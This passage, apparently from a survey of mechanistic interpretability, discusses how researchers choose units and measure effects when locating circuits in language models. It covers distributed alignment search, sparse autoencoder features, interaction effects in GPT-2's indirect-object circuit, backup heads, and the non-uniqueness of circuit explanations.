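Activation patching is an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the same theory to describe path patching as a chain of these interventions, each using values that result from earlier ones. The paper also extends the theory to cover variables that share neurons, which previous versions couldn't handle.

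In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that ordinary activation patching assumes each neuron has its own causal role. A similar objection applies to heads, because treating a whole-head patch as evidence about one variable assumes that nothing else in the head affects the answer.

### Distributed alignment search

In the AND network, the first input changes the hidden layer along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. The researcher should therefore patch along v and leave the rest of the vector alone. With a for the activation and v scaled to length 1, this patch is

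new a = a(base) + [a(source) · v − a(base) · v] v

The brackets contain the difference between the source and the base along v, which the formula adds to the base. In the example, the base activation (−0.34, 0.94) has a dot product of 0 with v, and the source activation (0.60, 1.28) has a dot product of 1. The patch therefore adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base, which gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts.

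Here one can work out v from the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the directions in networks where that isn't practical:

1. Write down an algorithm and pick the variable to look for.
2. Choose a place in the network, such as one layer at one token, and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the activation at that place. The rotation gives the vector new coordinates, each of which can mix all of the old ones.
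4. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activations.
5. Replace the chosen coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run.
6. Compare the answer with the one the algorithm gives after the same swap. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

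Geiger and colleagues tried this on a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if only one does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A natural algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

In the first layer of a small network that had learned the task perfectly, DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate results with an IIA of 1.00. Alignments restricted to whole neurons scored much lower. The best one from a search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the one closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73. The search evidently missed better alignments, but even 0.73 is far below 1.00.

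Not every algorithm fitted the network. When the proposed variable was the identity of the first object, the IIA in the first layer was about 0.5, which is chance. The successful subspaces also encoded sameness itself, since DAS couldn't isolate a part of the first pair's subspace that stored the first object's identity.

A second experiment shows that a subspace with a perfect score can be misinterpreted. Geiger and colleagues took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 1.00. But this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. The model was storing the two words there, and the researchers had described this as storing the relation between them.

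These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation, so they don't measure transfer to new inputs. The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, so DAS can find directions that control the output of a network that has learned nothing. Researchers still dispute whether a successful subspace patch shows what a network normally computes.

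### Directions inside the Name Movers

DAS needs a proposed algorithm. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, needs only the model's weights. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied it to the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. Leaving aside constants, the score that decides how much a head at position i attends to position j becomes a sum:

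score(i, j) = Σ σ_k (x_i · u_k)(x_j · v_k)

Here x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. Each term has its own pair of directions, u_k and v_k, and a strength, σ_k. A head in this model has 64 such terms, and the values it copies decompose similarly.

The researchers gave every term a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to keep the model's output close to the original with as few active terms as possible. With about 9% of the terms active, accuracy on IOI was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. Many of the strongest masks were in heads that Wang and colleagues had already placed in the circuit.

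Three terms in head 9.6, one of the Name Movers, appear to do different things:

| Term | What its scores follow | Examples | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token of the prompt | Far higher there than at any later token | 0.53 |
| 7 | Names as opposed to actions | "Jerry" +2.87, "went" −4.33 | 0.64 |
| 28 | Names, often more at their first mention | "Kevin" 5.22 at first, then 2.07 | 0.97 |

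Head 9.9, another Name Mover, has a term that scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower on average than the first. Wang and colleagues attributed this shift of attention away from the repeated name to the S-Inhibition heads, so their diagram may separate the heads' roles too sharply. Some of the other labels are weak. For example, a term in head 10.0 that supposedly favours the indirect object does so in only 54% to 59% of cases.

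All of these terms concern where a head attends, and the labels come from comparing scores across tokens. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established what each direction causes. Their causal test used a different task, completing sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In several heads, they replaced the values along directions that carry gender with the average values seen with the other gender.

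At normal strength, this flipped 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he". Doubling the directions' strength raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times normal strength both were 100%. The directions clearly affect the answer, but they fully control it only when they are much stronger than normal.

These directions suit tests of transfer because they come from the weights and so are the same for every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues say that terms 1 and 7 of head 9.6 behave consistently across tasks, though they illustrate this with individual prompts. However, the method can't separate features in superposition, because the directions on each side of the decomposition must be perpendicular and there can be no more of them than the matrix has dimensions.

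### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders can, in principle, separate such features, because they allow many more directions than dimensions. Kissane and colleagues write an activation as

activation = f1 d1 + f2 d2 + … + b + error

Each d is a learned direction of length 1, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. The strengths are never negative, and nearly all of them are 0 at any one token. The vector b is a constant, and the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

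For each layer of GPT-2 small, researchers trained one autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads, so a single feature can draw on several heads. On average, about 20 or fewer features were active per token, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled.

Wang and colleagues had found that the IOI circuit passes along the position of the repeated name, but not how the model represents that position. Kissane and colleagues helped answer this question by finding three important features in layer 5 that responded to a repeated name according to whether it had first appeared before or after the word "and", as in "John and Mary".

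They checked this without the autoencoder, by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name. The source prompts had different names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The patched model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of deleting these outputs. It kept 43% when the source prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and". A circuit diagram made of heads gives no reason to expect such a small change in wording to matter more than replacing all the names and moving them around.

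A feature circuit is a causal graph whose nodes are features of this kind. Marks and colleagues built such circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites their work as an example of combining features with circuits, but notes that autoencoders don't yield a unique set of features. The features also aren't always better units. In their benchmark of four tasks and five models, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was best at locating the variables of a proposed algorithm, while autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation.

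### What the view predicts

If directions are the real units of computation, the right direction should transfer even where the whole component doesn't. For example, a direction that encodes the position of a repeated name should have the same effect in any task that uses this information, whatever else the head is doing. The view would be weaker if directions learned on one set of prompts failed on new prompts as often as heads do, or if researchers had to learn new directions for every task.

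There is some evidence that learned structure can extend to new inputs. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied seven language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They started from the fact that adding up one fixed direction per word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. Their formula therefore combines a vector for each word with a vector for its role:

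representation = W (word 1 ⊗ role 1 + word 2 ⊗ role 2 + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b convert the sum into the model's own coordinates. Replacing a network's representations with ones built from this formula left its behaviour mostly unchanged. Editing the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" could also make the network behave as if the lawyer were the clever one.

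The formula also worked for combinations of word and role that were missing from the sentences it was fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject. This rule for combining words with roles transferred, so the search for stable units may have to include such rules as well as single directions. A new word in a familiar role is a modest change, so the prediction still needs testing on prompts with a different structure or a different task.

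## The case that a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

A patching score can fail to transfer even when the researcher has chosen the right unit. Suppose heads A and B both supply the name "Mary" on one prompt, but only head A supplies it on another. Patching head A would barely change the answer on the first prompt but would ruin it on the second. Head A does the same thing on both prompts, but its score differs because it also depends on what head B does.

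*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., June 2026, revised November 2026) argues that activation patching generally mixes a component's own effect with its dependence on other components. The paper gives a way to measure this dependence and applies that method to every head in the IOI circuit.

### Noising, denoising and the gap between them

Noising leaves the rest of the network on the clean prompt, while denoising leaves it on the corrupted one. Let Y(X, Z) be the model's score when it runs on prompt X while component M keeps the value it has on prompt Z. Then

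NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

INT = NIE − PIE

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). PIE is called "pure" because the clean information can reach the output only through M. The interaction effect (INT) is NIE minus PIE. A positive INT means that M contributes more when the rest of the network also runs on the clean prompt, and a negative INT means that it contributes less.

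Suppose a model's score is y = max(h1, h2), the larger of two heads' outputs, and both heads output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with h1 noised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with h1 denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising h1 has an effect of 0, denoising it has an effect of 1, and the interaction is −1. On another prompt, where h2 outputs 0 in every run, noising h1 has an effect of 1. The head's output changed from 1 to 0 in both noising experiments, so it behaved as a stable unit, but its noising score didn't transfer. Path patching the edge from h1 to y gives the same two results, because that edge is the head's only route to the output.

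Denoising gives 1 on both prompts, but it isn't the better method in general. If the score were the smaller of the two outputs, denoising h1 would have no effect on the first prompt, because h2 would still be 0, but it would have an effect of 1 on a prompt where h2 stayed at 1 throughout.

Epidemiologists are familiar with interactions like these. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of a stomach infection in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, so no single number would have described its effect on both groups.

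### Why every component has a bypass

In the toy model, h2 provides a bypass, a route by which the clean information reaches the output without going through h1. Every component of a transformer has a bypass. A head adds its output, h, to the rest of the residual stream at that point, r, which includes the output of the other heads in its layer. Noising the head replaces h but leaves r as it was on the clean prompt. An MLP block has a bypass because the residual stream it reads from also continues past it.

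The bypass would cause no trouble if everything later in the network were linear. The two terms would then make separate contributions to the score, and noising and denoising would agree. But later layers read the sum r + h and put it through normalisation, attention and MLP blocks, which are all non-linear, so the effect of changing h can depend on r. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that for small changes

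INT ≈ δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the same difference for its bypass. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which describes how the score curves as the residual stream changes. A bound of the same form holds for changes of any size:

|INT| ≤ K × ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖

The bars around each δ denote its length, and K is the greatest curvature in the region between the four runs. The interaction can therefore be large only if the component changes a lot, the bypass changes a lot, or the score curves sharply. It is zero if either change is zero or there is no curvature. In a test on six IOI heads, the researchers gradually moved each head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

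The size of the interaction thus depends partly on how different the two prompts are. To see how much this matters, the researchers ranked attention heads by noising and again by denoising, then computed the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On IOI in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15, so a head's rank under one method barely predicted its rank under the other.

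Using more similar prompts could reduce the interaction, but it also changes which heads the experiment can identify. If the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the experiment no longer identifies the heads that detect the repetition. Using three unrelated names reveals those heads, but it also makes the interaction large.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found very little interaction in small transformers that a compiler builds from hand-written programs. Some benchmarks use such models to test methods for finding circuits, so a method could do well on them without being tested on components that interact strongly.

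### The IOI heads under both scores

The most detailed results come from GPT-2 small. The researchers measured both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. These are some of the heads from the published circuit:

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
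| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect, 2.575, but the interaction cancels 2.281 of it, leaving 0.294. With the rest of the network on the clean prompt, other heads can also supply "Mary", so corrupting 9.9 does little harm. Ranking heads by noising would therefore place 9.9, the main Name Mover, twelfth.

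Ranking by denoising puts head 9.9 at the top but misses the early part of the circuit. The Previous Token heads, the induction heads and Duplicate Token head 3.0 all have pure effects of about 0. They pass information about a repeated name to later heads, and in a corrupted run those later heads process a prompt with no repeated name. The early heads' noising scores therefore consist almost entirely of interaction.

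The measured effect of head 9.6 depends heavily on the choice of patch. Wang and colleagues used path patching to corrupt the head's direct path to the output, and the logit difference dropped by a large amount. Noising the whole head instead raised the logit difference by 0.473. These results are compatible because later heads could respond when the whole head was noised but not during path patching, and their response more than made up for the loss. Path patching can exclude some interactions by freezing other heads, but its result then describes a network in which those heads can't react.

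The pure effects also vary across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than its average size. So even after switching from noising to denoising, a head's average score doesn't reliably predict its effect on a single prompt.

### What happens when several heads change together

Circuit studies usually score heads one at a time and then ablate them in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising a group has three parts:

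group effect = sum of PIEs + sum of INTs + sum of cross-interactions

Each set of two or more components in the group has one cross-interaction. For a pair, it measures how much more one component matters once the other is gone. In the toy model, noising both heads lowers the score from 1 to 0. The pure effects add up to 2, the individual interactions add up to −2, and the cross-interaction is 1, which gives the correct total of 1. The individual noising scores add up to 0, so a researcher who relied on them would conclude that neither head mattered.

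A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test one by one, but testing pairs can still be informative. The study tested the early MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts that give the first year of a war and the first two digits of the last year, so that the model has to pick a later year. Counting layers from zero, ablating the MLP block in layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, because each block partly compensates when the other is ablated.

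A negative cross-interaction can mean that two components work in series, because ablating one then reduces the additional damage from ablating the other. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads had negative cross-interactions with every Previous Token, Duplicate Token and induction head.

The S-Inhibition heads had positive cross-interactions with the Negative Name Movers. The largest was 0.630, between heads 8.6 and 10.7. Noising 10.7 increases the logit difference by 1.249 in the intact model, but by only about 0.62 when 8.6 is already ablated. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to, so it probably reduces the logit difference less when the model is already less likely to answer "Mary".

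Ablating all 144 heads hurt performance less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit, so with the circuit gone, the other 118 heads must on balance have pushed the model away from the right answer. Testing those heads only in the intact model might never have revealed this. The researchers also attribute much of the variation in faithfulness scores between prompts to interactions between components.

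### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Backup heads are the best-known case of components whose effect changes with the rest of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

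Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which also includes the responses of later layers. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

When a layer was ablated, later layers partly compensated for it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The increased contribution from later attention layers is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

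Ablation can still detect a component that has backups. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if backups restore 70% of what a head adds to a logit, ablating the head still lowers the logit by the other 30%. Ablation therefore underestimates the head's effect, but a large effect can remain noticeable.

It isn't clear why models would learn to do this. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that have replacements. They studied only whole layers, so their results don't identify the heads responsible.

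*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As it did so, the backup heads' response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying lost nearly all of their effect. Another experiment left the retrieval heads in place but cut their direct input to selected later heads, and the backup heads' response barely increased. Cutting individual edges, as path patching does, can therefore miss a response that appears when the whole component is removed.

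"Backup" also covers at least two different patterns. Head 10.10 contributes less when the rest of the network has the clean prompt, as a head should when others can do the same work, but ablating the three Name Movers together didn't measurably increase its importance. Head 11.2 showed the opposite pattern. It had almost no individual interaction but a cross-interaction of 0.596 with the Name Movers as a group, meaning that its contribution changes when those heads are ablated.

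### Whether anything is being repaired

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a head that seems to take on a new function after an ablation is still performing its original one. On their account, some components always counteract a signal from earlier in the network. Ablation weakens the signal, so these components counteract it less, which looks like repair.

An ordinary ablation can't separate the two explanations because it compares only two states, with and without the component. The researchers instead varied the strength of a signal. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for more than half of the difference between the two answers. They then set these neurons to a range of values, or doses:

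- At a dose of 1, the core has its normal value for the statement.
- At a dose of −1, it has its value for a matched statement with the opposite answer.
- At a dose of 0, it is halfway between them.

If a later unit were a backup that switched on when the core failed, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Within this range, it mostly followed a straight line instead:

contribution = own + γ × dose

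The constant "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the right answer's score by 2.1 in the intact model, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at two intermediate doses, depending on the model.

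Of 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The researchers had selected units with a visible link to words about truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other units. They also tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could influence followed the rule, all as counterweights.

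If this account is right, a counterweight may be a more stable unit than it appears, because it responds to the core by the same rule before and after the ablation, even though its contribution can change from harmful to helpful. A description of that rule might transfer where "a neuron that lowers the right answer" would not. However, the evidence for chat models comes from a single task, and the linear relationship breaks down at doses far beyond −1.

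### AND gates, OR gates and missed causes

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates. Two heads form an OR gate if either is enough to produce the behaviour. Noising one changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. They form an AND gate if the model needs both. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising only one does nothing. Redundant backup heads resemble an OR gate, and heads that depend on one another in sequence resemble an AND gate.

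Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn this into a method for sorting edges. They find one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They label edges that appear only in the noising circuit as AND edges, those only in the denoising circuit as OR edges, and those in both as ADDER edges, whose contributions add together.

They checked the AND, OR and ADDER labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more than removing one. OR gates almost always joined heads from the same group in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND gates usually joined heads from different groups. One would expect these patterns if OR gates join redundant heads and AND gates join heads that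 depend on one another.

Combining the two searches gave circuits about as faithful as those from noising alone. Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage, which suggests that they had left out fewer important parts. But if one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will be mislabeled as AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues had both searches keep roughly the same number.

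The gates also don't account for everything Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. Induction head 5.5 and Negative Name Mover 10.7 both have positive interactions, but for different reasons. Head 5.5's signal is useful only in the right context, as in an AND gate. Head 10.7 harms the answer in both runs, but less so in the clean one. The sign of an interaction is therefore only a clue to what a component does.

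*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem of redundant causes with an example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first, Billy's is a backup, and an experimenter can discover its importance only by first removing Suzy's.

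A related problem is that causation isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. Similarly, a head can affect a second head that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output. A circuit diagram with an arrow from the first head to the second and another from the second to the output can therefore mislead readers about the first head's effect on the output, even if each arrow is correct.

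Researchers who keep only the nodes that change the final answer may lose the explanation of how an important node arises. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but no nodes leading into it. When he searched for causes of that feature instead of the answer, he found features for individual numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

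Mueller recommends using varied prompts, patching in both directions, and testing some combinations of components. He also notes that the problem should not be exaggerated, because several causes of the same effect usually add up in neural networks, so each makes a measurable difference. When he wrote in 2024, nobody had shown a group of components in a large language model that were all active at once and fully redundant.

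### Why smaller units don't remove the interaction

Splitting heads into directions helps when a head carries several pieces of information that researchers have treated as one. It doesn't remove the bypass, because a direction is still one term in the residual stream's sum. Patching it leaves everything else unchanged, including the rest of its own head's output. In the earlier example of a head with features f and g, patching f alone gave consistent results because the task scores were simple sums. If a score had been max(f, g), the effect of patching f would still have depended on g.

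Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore argue that changing the unit of analysis doesn't reliably eliminate interactions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found 68 neurons and directions that respond to a core signal, which supports this argument because these units are much smaller than heads. Larger units don't solve the problem either. Treating a group of heads as one node hides the interactions among them, but the group still has a bypass. Only the whole residual stream at a given layer has no bypass, and it is too large to explain much.

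They propose reporting the interaction alongside the score. A researcher would patch each component in both directions and compare the results. A large gap is a sign that the score depends on the state of the rest of the network and may not hold on other prompts. Large cross-interactions are a sign that choosing the heads with the highest individual scores will miss some that matter only in combination. The researcher can then use further ablations to find out what causes these interactions.

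Measuring interactions works best when the model has distinct groups of heads with known roles, as in the IOI circuit. Where many components share several functions, an interaction combines many relationships and is hard to interpret. A small interaction doesn't guarantee that a result will transfer, because the measurement compares only two states of the rest of the network, and a new prompt may produce a different one.

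Researchers can test this explanation for a given failure of transfer by restoring the rest of the network to its state on the first prompt. In the toy model, noising h1 has no effect on the first prompt and an effect of 1 on the second. Forcing h2 to 1 on the second prompt makes the effect 0 again, so the difference came from h2. If a real head's effect still differed with the rest of the network restored, the head itself would be doing something different on the new prompt.

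## The case that the evidence does not single out one circuit or one unit

Several circuits may pass the same tests on the original prompts, so a failed transfer might only reflect which of them the search happened to return. The views described so far assume instead that a model has one right circuit for a behaviour and that failed transfer means researchers have described it badly.

In the toy model with the score y = max(h1, h2), when both heads output 1, a circuit containing only h1 and a circuit containing only h2 both give the right score, so no faithfulness test on that prompt can distinguish them. On a prompt where h1 still outputs 1 but h2 outputs 0, only the h1 circuit gives the right score. Two researchers who chose different circuits on the first prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the result transfers to the second.

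Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to interpretability in *Position*, arguing that experiments usually narrow the hypotheses down to an equivalence class, a set that those experiments can't tell apart. Ablating a circuit measures the effect of that ablation, which isn't enough to show that the behaviour has a unique location.

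### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can list all the candidate circuits and test each one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks trained to compute logic gates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which are different algorithms with different intermediate results.

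Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts, as in path patching. Others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as in DAS. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches and found more than one answer at every step.

| Question | Standard for a right answer | Answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | The circuit alone makes no errors | 85 circuits |
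| What does a given circuit compute along the way? | Every neuron's activations fit a logic gate | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | IIA of 1 | Both of the algorithms tested |
| Where in the network does the algorithm run? | IIA of 1 | 159 mappings for the two algorithms |

Some of the 85 circuits may be near-copies of each other, because the search didn't require a circuit to be as small as possible. But near-copies can't explain why a single circuit had hundreds of interpretations, or why two algorithms both got perfect scores. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

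The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had only one interpreted circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

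It isn't clear how far this applies to language models, and nobody can list all their circuits to find out. Training one small network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model performs far more tasks, which could leave less room for alternative explanations, but it also has far more components.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

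Méloux and colleagues matched each variable of an algorithm to particular neurons. DAS is more flexible because it can rotate the activations first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any invertible function in place of the rotation. They proved that some such function always gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

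- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real models. They also prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

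The theorem works because, if an activation preserves all the information about the input, a sufficiently complex function can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the researcher swaps a variable, the inverse function can return an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. In that case, the function carries out the algorithm, and the researcher wrongly attributes it to the network.

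Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tried to align a simple IOI algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained an invertible neural network as the alignment function. With eight layers, it reached near-perfect IIA on the 410M model throughout training, even when the model's weights were random, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The method also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The experiments therefore go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

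The natural reply is to allow only linear functions, as DAS does. Linear functions can do much less computation of their own, so a good score depends more on the network. With this restriction, the score can distinguish trained models from untrained ones and one layer from another. In the 410M model, the linear score roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 1 only at the end of training. On the hierarchical equality task from the original DAS experiments, linear functions did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear functions did well in all of them.

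The usual justification for this limit is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces. The transformer's architecture offers some support because every head and MLP block reads the residual stream through a linear projection, which can easily pick out a variable that lies along a direction. But an MLP block can also decode information stored in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings. They find their own linear results suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring them. Linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model, so these functions may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear functions where there is reason to expect linear encoding.

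Even a strict limit on which mappings are allowed doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The 159 XOR mappings used groups of neurons with no rotation, which is a stricter limit than DAS imposes.

Testing on new kinds of input is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment function on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the IIA was low. An alignment can therefore score well on new sentences with familiar names but fail when the names change.

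### Learned features and untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders don't settle which unit to use, because their features aren't unique either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* credits this finding to Leask and colleagues (2025). The paper also cites a 2026 study in which individual features varied between separately trained autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. If that result is general, a subspace may be a safer unit than a single feature for comparing studies.

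Researchers can check whether a method finds structure in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example using a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier could predict from the model's activations, with some success, whether a sentence was positive or negative. A random network still passes along information about its input, so the classifier's success didn't show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

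The paper recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomised versions of it. Randomising only one block, or using a partly trained model, can help narrow down where a result comes from. Sutter and colleagues' most complex alignment functions would fail this comparison, because they did as well on random models as on trained ones.

Even if an explanation passes the comparison with a random network, other explanations may also fit. The trained network may contain redundant pathways, and the comparison can't show which of them it uses, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions to find out.

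### Different circuits with the same performance

Having many possible circuits matters less if they all do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. In the corrupted prompts, random words replaced the second copy of the five.

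The researchers kept this task fixed and changed only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a fifth condition that sampled words from all four according to their frequency. For each model and condition, they ran a circuit search called ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC starts from the full graph and removes an edge whenever the output stays within a set distance of the full model's without it.

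In the largest model, two circuits for different word-frequency bands shared 36.6% of their combined edges on average, while two circuits for the same band shared 38.5%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from running the search again. A difference of this size between one circuit for rare words and one for common words is not enough to show that the model handles them differently.

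The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In all five models, their average accuracy was only two or three percentage points higher on their own band than on the others. The gap was larger for some pairs in the 1.4B model, where circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges that the others use. Calling the circuits "interchangeable" is therefore more accurate on average than for every pair.

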